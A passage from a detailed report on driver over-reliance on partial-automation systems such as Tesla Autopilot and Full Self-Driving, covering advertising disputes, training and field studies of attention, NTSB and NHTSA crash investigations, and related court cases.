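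In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and on 17 February the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would suspend neither licence. Tesla also dropped Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn False-Advertising Ruling on Autopilot, FSD*.

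Tesla complied but did not accept the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked a California court to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes Tesla's lawyers as calling the ruling wrongful and baseless. They argue that the DMV never proved that consumers had been misled into thinking the cars could operate unsupervised. By 2023, Tesla had also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the First Amendment protects the names as free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

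The argument about proof deserves to be taken seriously, because almost everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment knew that the driver must pay attention, whichever name they had heard. Even for Autopilot, about half of the people in Teoh's survey did not call hands-free driving safe. Neither study tested the name "Full Self-Driving", however. A buyer can also know that she must supervise the car and still badly overestimate what it will do when her attention lapses, as the AutonoDrive group did. The claim about trips without any action by the driver is harder to defend than either name, because the cars could not make such trips. The DMV's long silence may matter legally, but it doesn't show what drivers believed.

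In a separate dispute over the same advertising, Tesla customers in California sued over the claim that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. A lower court allowed thousands of them to proceed together. On 16 October 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order because the customers could not show that every member of the group had seen the claim, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports.

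The judges did not decide whether the statement was false or misled anyone who read it, and the case continues. They were not reviewing the DMV's finding either. But their objection resembles a weakness of the owner survey, which is that nobody knows which advertisements each owner had seen.

### Europe asks before the car goes on sale

European authorities have had more leverage over the name because Tesla needs their approval to offer the system. In October 2026 the company renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name misleading (Schock, *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, 2026). Regulators objected to it because the system needs constant supervision and the driver remains fully responsible (The News International, *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe*,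 2026).

Germany had still not approved the renamed system in October, and Schock gives December as the earliest date for a vote at European Union level. Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, and nobody had confirmed any change to the European software. For a short time, similar cars therefore carry different names on two continents. Comparing their drivers would be closer to an experiment than the owner survey, though European and American drivers also differ in many other ways.

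The two approaches differ most in timing. California's department spent about five years dealing with advertising that buyers had already seen, and finally threatened to suspend a dealer licence for a month. In Germany, the minister objected before any private owner could legally switch the system on.

### Safety statistics as advertising

Crash statistics, like product names, can raise trust, and they look more like evidence. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car on Full Self-Driving was ten times safer. At a shareholder meeting in November, chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes and said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive". Reuters examined the figures in May 2026 with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom judged the figures misleading marketing.

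The largest error was comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, but compared them with a national count of all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of them milder. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's advantage in distance driven between crashes fell from about tenfold to about threefold.

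Even that figure is not a fair measure of the software. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Drivers use the system mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and can switch it off when the traffic becomes difficult. Tesla also leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after the system disengages, whereas federal reporting rules use a 30-second window. In November Tesla stopped mixing in data from Autopilot, which is meant for motorways, but it kept the mismatched airbag comparison and still claims a sevenfold advantage. Because of these flaws, the true advantage is unknown and could be zero.

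Even if the figure were exactly right, it would describe a car with a person supervising it. As a hypothetical example, if the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, the cars will crash once every million miles. A driver who thinks the software alone is that safe, and starts texting, has overestimated it a thousandfold.

Tesla's website warns that the current features need active supervision and do not make the car autonomous, and Tesla has often cited such disclaimers when sued over crashes. As of May, the company had not permitted texting. It did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. In a June letter to the regulator (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to over-rely on the system. This is plausible, given the effects of a photograph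 and a tone of voice in Singer and Jenness's experiment, but the senators cite no study of drivers who had seen the statistics.

### What manuals and training achieve

Accurate instructions exist for all these systems. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but nearly half of the people in Teoh's survey thought a system with that name didn't require hands on the wheel. Dealers are an unreliable substitute for the manual. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers posed as customers in the Boston area and spoke to salespeople for six brands, many of whom explained safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly.

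Training can teach drivers particular facts. In another IIHS experiment, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said what its systems were doing. Half had first received a brief orientation to the dashboard icons. Many in this trained group could tell when lane centring was inactive, which most of the untrained group could not. But they often couldn't explain why it had stopped, and most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's range.

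More vivid training can raise drivers' confidence along with their knowledge. In Singer and Jenness's study, people who rode along for a demonstration found it more useful for learning to activate the system than the video group found the video. On their own drive, they kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the video group. They were also the least likely to respond within four seconds when the system handed back control, and this difference between forms of training was significant. Perhaps they had watched the car perform well for longer than anyone else. They may also have expected the researcher beside them to speak up if something was wrong.

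Most drivers get no formal training and learn by trial and error. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes an attempt to find lessons that people would take voluntarily. Participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route and were offered training but not told to use it. Half could watch a video while parked, and half could play short interactive messages at set points along the road. More than 80 per cent of those offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them. The researchers did not test whether the lessons worked, and they chose quiet, straight stretches of road for the messages, which would be difficult to arrange for every owner.

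Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Five other countries have since accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests.

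A compulsory quiz at least reaches people who never open a manual, but how much it improves calibration will depend on the questions. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants could have passed a quiz on the driver's duty to watch the road, including those who wrongly believed that the car was monitoring the next lane. Questions about specific limits would have exposed that mistake. Drivers would also have to remember the answers. In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, which followed 15 people over two months, drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered.

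## How trust and attention change over months of use

The drivers in Beggiato's two-month study forgot the limitations they had never encountered, because most of what they knew came from using the car. When a car runs wide on a bend, the driver learns not to trust it on such bends. If it then covers 500 km without a mistake, she learns that watching it made no difference, since she never had to correct anything. After three months she may know the car's faults well and still look at the road less than she did on her first day.

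### Limits that drivers meet

Even a short drive can make trust more selective. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) asked 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, none of whom had been in a Level 2 car, how far they would trust one in 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants then drove one for about 20 minutes on motorway, urban and rural roads, with an expert beside them. They answered the same questions immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

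Average trust rose from 4.21 to 4.62 for ordinary motorway driving, which all the cars could handle, but fell from 3.63 to 2.81 for a motorway bend. The gap between the two situations tripled, from 0.58 to 1.81 points, an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution. Singer and Jenness found the opposite after a drive of similar length, when more people wrongly expected the car to slow for tight curves. The most likely reason for the difference is that most of the Dutch drivers had felt a car stray out of its lane on a tight bend.

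Participants also came to trust the cars less in heavy rain, at night and when a deer crosses the road, although they had experienced none of these situations. Their lower trust was justified for the deer, because none of the cars could detect animals. They may have learned this from the expert who explained the systems as they drove, or a few wobbles on bends may have lowered their opinion of the car in general. The study had no comparison group that heard the expert but never drove, so it is hard to say how much the driving itself contributed.

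*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a Munich simulator experiment, tested whether experiencing a system's limits also changes what drivers do. Over 9 to 13 days, 45 people took five 25-minute city drives with a hands-free Level 2 system that warned them if they looked away for too long. For 22 people the system worked perfectly. For the other 23, it reached a limit, such as a difficult left turn, five times per drive and gave four seconds' notice before switching off. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car headed for a roadworks barrier without slowing down or warning the driver, while the display still showed the system as active.

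Drivers who had experienced the announced limits reacted significantly faster than drivers whose car had always worked. Four of the 23 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one of those hit the barrier. In the other group, eight of the 22 came that close and two hit the barrier. The drivers who had experienced the limits also trusted the car less on average (3.21 against 3.54 out of 5).

The difference in trust is less convincing because this group already trusted the car less before the first drive, when nobody had encountered a limit. The researchers tested the two groups months apart and did not assign participants at random, so some of the difference in reactions may come from who volunteered.

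Trust seems to settle quickly. Nkusi and colleagues report that in Beggiato's study of adaptive cruise control, trust levelled off by the fifth of ten drives. In a Munich study, trust rose gradually over the first few sessions and fell slightly on the days between them. Attention may take longer to settle, and researchers have mostly studied it by filming people in borrowed cars.

### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

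The best-known of these trials come from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, which lent Volvo S90 saloons to people around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them. Pilot Assist, the car's Level 2 system, requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted two signs of disengagement: handling a phone or the car's controls, and taking both hands off the wheel.

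IIHS first announced that the ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show such signs after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The researchers then found errors in the video coding, and the corrected figure is more than three times as likely, according to a notice added to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

The notice also reports that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the follow-up study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), that figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving late in the month. The odds had risen about tenfold since the first fortnight, but the same ten drivers had both hands off for only 6.2 per cent of their later time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5 per cent.

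The follow-up added 19 drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, without the researchers asking, so the researchers divided the 29 drivers into three groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | Steering assistance drops out less often | As B, with more urgent hands-on-wheel warnings |
| Training emphasised | Limits | Limits | Benefits |
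| Pilot Assist use analysed, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 18.0 hours |
| Pilot Assist use analysed, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Time on secondary tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time on secondary tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time on secondary tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B did fewer secondary tasks with Pilot Assist on than when they drove manually, which suggests they were monitoring it. By the second fortnight, they did more with it on. Group C spent more than 30 per cent of its Pilot Assist time on secondary tasks from the start, and this barely changed.

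The better software may not explain group C's behaviour, because too much else differed. The researchers had also changed their recruitment, from people who commuted five days a week to people who drove at least 100 motorway miles a week. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the team could not be sure that the differences had anything to do with the software.

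The hours in the table suggest a simpler explanation, that group C may have gone through the same change within days. In the analysed footage, each member of group A used Pilot Assist for an average of about 16 minutes over the whole month, while each member of group C used it for two hours in the first fortnight. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that heavy motorway use may explain why group C was distracted so early.

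The evidence for a rise in secondary tasks in groups A and B is weak, because the late-month results for these 20 people come from only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist driving. Group B's increase came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, which totaled roughly nine minutes, and one or two long meals could account for most of that. In group A, the threefold rise in the odds of a secondary task was not statistically significant.

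Group C's figure includes any time a driver held a phone, although drivers in this group actively manipulated one for less than 1 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist. Their hands were busy for a third of the time, but the figure does not measure how often they took their eyes off the road.

### Counting hours instead of weeks

In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, Klauer, Han and colleagues studied 82 of the 120 drivers who had borrowed Level 2 cars for four weeks in an American government study. They compared behaviour during the first three hours with the system on, the next five, and everything after that. High-risk secondary tasks such as texting became more common from one phase to the next while the system was running. When it was available but switched off, they became less common. This is better evidence than the Volvo trials that the automation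 matters, because drivers who were merely getting comfortable in a borrowed car should have texted more in both conditions.

In the University of Utah study *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars to commuters for six to eight weeks and told them to leave the automation off one day each week. Secondary tasks increased over the weeks, even on the manual days. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because drivers were still conscious of the camera. Some of the rise in secondary tasks in any such trial may therefore come from drivers forgetting the camera.

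The Utah team also tested drivers' attention on two stretches of motorway before and after those weeks. At first, drivers paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. By the end, their attention with automation had fallen on the simpler stretch but not significantly on the more demanding one, and recordings of brain activity showed no decline in attention on either. Over the same weeks, the cars issued more warnings, and drivers said they were increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander. They also used the automation less in difficult conditions. These drivers had apparently learned where the automation needed supervision and relaxed elsewhere, which is sensible as long as the automation fails only where they expect it to.

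How much people trusted automated systems did not influence how they rated the experience of using one, which surprised Strayer and colleagues.

### Where owners look

People who own their cars have had longer to form habits. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* analysed video of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Glances down or towards the centre screen increased immediately after they switched Autopilot on, and so did driving with no hands on the wheel.

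The speed of that change matters because attention also fades within a single session. In a 1948 experiment described by Scientific American, people watching a clock hand for irregularities became much less accurate after half an hour. Such tiredness builds up gradually, so it cannot explain a change that comes as soon as the system is on. That change looks more like a habit the owners already had before the drive.

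*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used data from 290 occasions when owners took back control in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most frequent were glances down or at the centre of the dashboard that were unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds. Glances at the road hardly changed in length.

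### The case that drivers stay vigilant

The main evidence on the other side is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 analysis by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of these situations, responded in time in another 4.5 per cent, and never responded slowly or missed it. Fridman's team concluded that these drivers had kept their "functional vigilance", meaning they could still spot critical signals and judge when to take over.

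Fridman's team measured whether drivers acted in time when it mattered, which has an advantage over counting glances. Looking at a phone for two seconds is more dangerous beside a slip road than on an empty straight road, but a glance count treats them alike.

But the sample consisted of disengagements, and Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car initiated only 0.5 per cent of them. Nearly every case therefore began with a driver deciding to take over. The method could catch a driver who reacted late, but not one who never noticed a hazard that the car happened to avoid. For example, if a driver is reading a message while the car passes a wobbling cyclist with enough room, Autopilot stays on and the researchers have nothing to examine.

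The data also contained no crashes, which is unsurprising because the cars covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. If inattentive supervision caused one crash every million miles, the chance of seeing none in that distance would be about 89 per cent.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* raises a further objection about who took part. The researchers recruited owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts gather, and they screened the people who borrowed cars and gave them more training than a buyer gets. The article's author discloses a quarrel with Fridman, but the objection holds despite it. Fridman's team acknowledged that problems might emerge over longer periods. They also thought that familiarity with Autopilot's shortcomings might have kept drivers alert.

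These findings can be reconciled, because owners can look away more on easy stretches and still look up before a junction or a merging lorry. The first habit appears in the glance studies and the second in the work by Fridman's team, and the Utah drivers showed signs of both. Neither kind of study tests well how drivers respond to a failure they have no reason to expect. Researchers staged such a failure in the Munich simulator after drivers had spent less than two and a half hours with the system, and 12 of the 45 drivers collided or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

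### When an update changes the car

What a driver has learned about a system's limits applies to the software that was running at the time. Many cars now download new versions over the air, often overnight. The driver trusts the system just as much the next morning, even though the update may have changed how reliable it is.

Such a change can be hard to notice, as the Volvo project shows. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the 2017 update but hardly described it. A researcher who knew the cars well discovered on a test drive that the steering assistance no longer dropped out in tunnels, through curves or past exits without lane lines. An owner who had learned to take the wheel at one of those exits would have been too wary there after the update, at least for a while.

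This kind of under-trust should correct itself, because the driver soon sees that the car performs well. Two other effects of updates are more worrying. An update can introduce a fault on a road where the car has driven well for a year, and the driver will have no reason to watch for it. An update that removes frequent small errors also removes the reminders that kept the driver watching, while rarer and more serious errors may remain. If Fridman's team were right that Autopilot's imperfections helped keep its drivers alert, a better version would need another way to keep them alert.

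These effects are plausible but almost untested. No one in the Volvo project drove the car both before and after an update, so researchers cannot tell from the three groups how a person's trust adjusts to one. Reagan and colleagues see the updates as an opportunity as well as a nuisance, because researchers who document them can compare how people behave with each version. To learn how an update changes a driver's existing trust, researchers would also have to film the same people before and after it.

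### After the first few months

Very little research follows the same drivers for longer than two months with a Level 2 system. One of the longest trials is a Dutch study, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022). It followed newcomers for a month without assistance and then for two months in which they could use it as they liked. On motorways, Tesla drivers used it 63 per cent of the time and BMW drivers 57 per cent. The researchers had hoped to judge attention from drivers' head position, but this did not work, so the study provides more evidence about use than about attention.

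The only data on longer periods are snapshots of people who already own such cars. Klauer's team included 33 owners with several months to more than a year of experience. Like the newcomers, they looked away from the road for longer with the system on. They also drove 2.66 mph faster on average with it on than when it was available but off, although this may be because drivers switch it on where traffic flows freely.

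Reagan and colleagues report that some Tesla owners interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had defeated the car's sensors to avoid its reminders to steer. Such drivers know the system very well. We cannot tell from the interviews how common this is among owners, or whether these drivers were ever careful. In an IIHS study of Tesla's reminders, drivers new to the system also learned within a month to silence them quickly while doing other things.

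The Drive quotes Elon Musk as saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users, who have become too used to the system. This is consistent with growing complacency, but experienced users probably also drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the crashes even if their attention never declined.

Population surveys cover more years but provide less information about individual drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that American drivers' trust in and preference for Level 2 systems grew between 2019 and 2025. The cars improved over those years and more people encountered them, so the trend may have little to do with how ownership affects drivers.

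Evidence on hands-free systems is even more limited, although carmakers are rapidly adopting them. The Munich drives took place in a simulator over less than two weeks. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied how 14 drivers on real roads responded when the system switched itself off. None of these trials covers more than a small fraction of the five years a buyer might keep a hands-free car.

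## What crash investigations show about over-reliance

The trials with borrowed cars recorded many hours of inattention that did no harm. Crash investigators instead start with a wreck and try to establish what the driver was doing. Two American agencies have done most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a few crashes in depth and makes nonbinding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, looks for defects across many crashes and can seek a recall.

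### How investigators infer over-reliance

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) defines over-reliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations its makers did not design it for. The report covers two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

Investigators first work out from how far away an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and convert that distance into seconds at the car's speed. Then they check the car's crash recorder for braking or steering before the impact. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in about 117 metres, so one who had five seconds and neither braked nor steered was probably not watching. Logs from the assistance system may show whether it was on, which warnings it gave and when it last sensed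 hands on the wheel. Phone records, and cabin cameras in newer cars, can help show what the driver was doing.

This evidence can establish that a driver failed to respond. To attribute the failure to over-reliance, investigators must also judge that the driver would have watched the road more closely without the system, because people also look at their phones in cars with no automation. Investigators may point to ignored warnings or signs that the driver knew the system well, but the judgement can still be uncertain. In one of the Ford crashes, the NTSB listed over-reliance among the causes, although alcohol had also impaired the driver and investigators never interviewed them.

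A driver can also look at a hazard and miss it. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57 per cent of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. A driver who glances up briefly on an empty motorway also gets a short view of a road where hazards are rare.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that crash files contain only crashes, so they cannot show how often over-reliance does no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers were looking away in 80 per cent of crashes. Looking away would multiply the risk by about nine if drivers look away for 30 per cent of the time the system is on, but by less than two if they look away for 70 per cent of it. Investigators know only the percentage for crashes, and the trials that could supply the percentage for all driving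 with the system on involved other drivers on other roads.

### Four crashes the NTSB investigated

The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned across the highway in front of a Tesla Model S, which ran under the trailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stay disengaged for so long.

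In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, entered the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, accelerated, and hit the barrier at the end. The driver, who had a game running on his phone, did not brake or steer, and he died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot had steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and over-relied on Autopilot. He had previously told his family that the car veered towards the same barrier, so a better manual would probably not have saved him.

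The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A lorry crossed the path of a Tesla Model 3 whose driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel for most of that time, and neither he nor the car braked or steered. The board again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's over-reliance. It also faulted Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions the system was designed for. If this was over-reliance, the driver had probably formed the habit on earlier drives, like the owners in the glance studies.

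In March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo fitted with its own self-driving system in Tempe, Arizona, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had a television programme streaming on a phone and looked up about a second before the car struck her. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator was paid and specifically trained to watch the road but did not keep watching, which makes it harder to expect steady attention from an owner driving home.

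### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

In an investigation it closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. It sorted the remaining 467 by what had happened.

| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
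|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The Tesla slid off course with Autopilot on, for example on a wet road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off the automatic steering, while cruise control stayed on |

The frontal crashes are the main evidence of over-reliance. Thirteen of them killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that, in the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least ten seconds in 19, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. Among 135 crashes with a record of the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78 per cent steered in the last second or not at all.

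In more than half of the measured cases, an attentive driver would have had time to stop or steer away. The closing summary describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving adequate time to avoid or soften the impact, but that is less certain because about half of them have no measurement of how long the hazard was visible. For crashes after August 2022, the agency also relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had videos and logs for only some crashes.

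The accidental overrides suggest another kind of mistake. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's steering switched off the automatic steering. These drivers may have had a fair idea of how well Autopilot steers without realising that it had stopped. Lowering their trust in Autopilot would not have corrected the belief that it was still steering.

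NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention with a design that encouraged them to trust it, leaving a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks. The agency inferred drivers' expectations from the crashes and the car's design rather than measuring them directly. It also did not establish how many similar crashes the same people would have had without Autopilot.

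### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The Autopilot review counted 75 crashes involving the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) separately from its main groups. NHTSA has since opened two investigations into FSD. In September, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) did not describe either as closed.

One investigation concerns Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, and software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes and had found nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system missed the problem or warned the driver only just before the impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have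 affected three of the nine. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, which is required before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

Drivers must watch the road whether or not the car warns them, but after months without a warning, they can come to assume that no warning means the system is working. If the car can't detect that its cameras are failing, the driver gets no warning when one is needed.

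The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. It began with 58 incidents, which included more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Some cars drove through red lights, and NHTSA notes that at least some of these appeared to stop completely first. Seeing the car stop gives the driver evidence that it recognised the light, so the driver may relax just before it moves off. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

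In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from federal filings and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from such records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

When courts decide who should pay for a crash, they can hold the manufacturer partly responsible for the driver's over-reliance. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that he drove through a junction at 62 mph and hit a couple's car. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

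In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a business group supporting Tesla argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

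The percentages divide legal responsibility but don't estimate how likely McGee would have been to reach for his phone in a car without Autopilot, which researchers studying over-reliance would want to know. Tesla also maintained that he had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the system's control of speed.

### Katy, and why first accounts need vehicle data

An accelerator pedal was also central to a more recent case. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system had been on. Tesla's head of self-driving replied on social media that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (The Straits Times, 2026).

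Data from the car supported Tesla. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July, states that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver's account was accurate but left out the most important fact, that he had overridden the system. On this evidence, he did not crash by leaving the driving to the car. The data do not show why he pressed the pedal, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

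After a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, in 2021, a local constable said he was "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat (CleanTechnica, 2021). Investigators found evidence that somebody had been. When the NTSB (2021) tested a similar car on the same road, the automatic steering that Autopilot needs was not available.

Early accounts of a crash can also omit that automation was on. After the 2024 Ford crashes, police could not tell from the cars whether BlueCruise had been on, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out. American rules do not require cars to record this. These errors attract less attention because nobody links the crash to automation.

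### Why Tesla dominates the crash reports

Since July 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. The requirement covers crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, according to the NTSB. The next-highest manufacturer had reported 99, and nine had reported fewer than ten each.

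Much of this difference comes from how manufacturers learn about crashes. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and this was the source for 83 per cent of its reports. Ford's cars do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of one of its two fatal 2024 crashes from an online forum and of the other when the NTSB contacted it. Other manufacturers have many cars that could be involved, since more than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla had lane centring.

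Automatic reporting probably does not explain the whole difference. Without the reports that came from its cars' own data, Tesla would still have about 415, four times as many as the next manufacturer. NHTSA also concluded in 2024 that Tesla's data transmission did not fully account for the gap. Tesla owners may use their systems for more miles, or the systems may allow more inattention. Publicity may also make owners and police more likely to mention Autopilot. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because manufacturers do not have to report how far people drive with the systems on.

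Even Tesla's reports are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-recorded crashes. Tesla also took seven months to report the fatal crash in the poor-visibility case. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous other reports that arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed.

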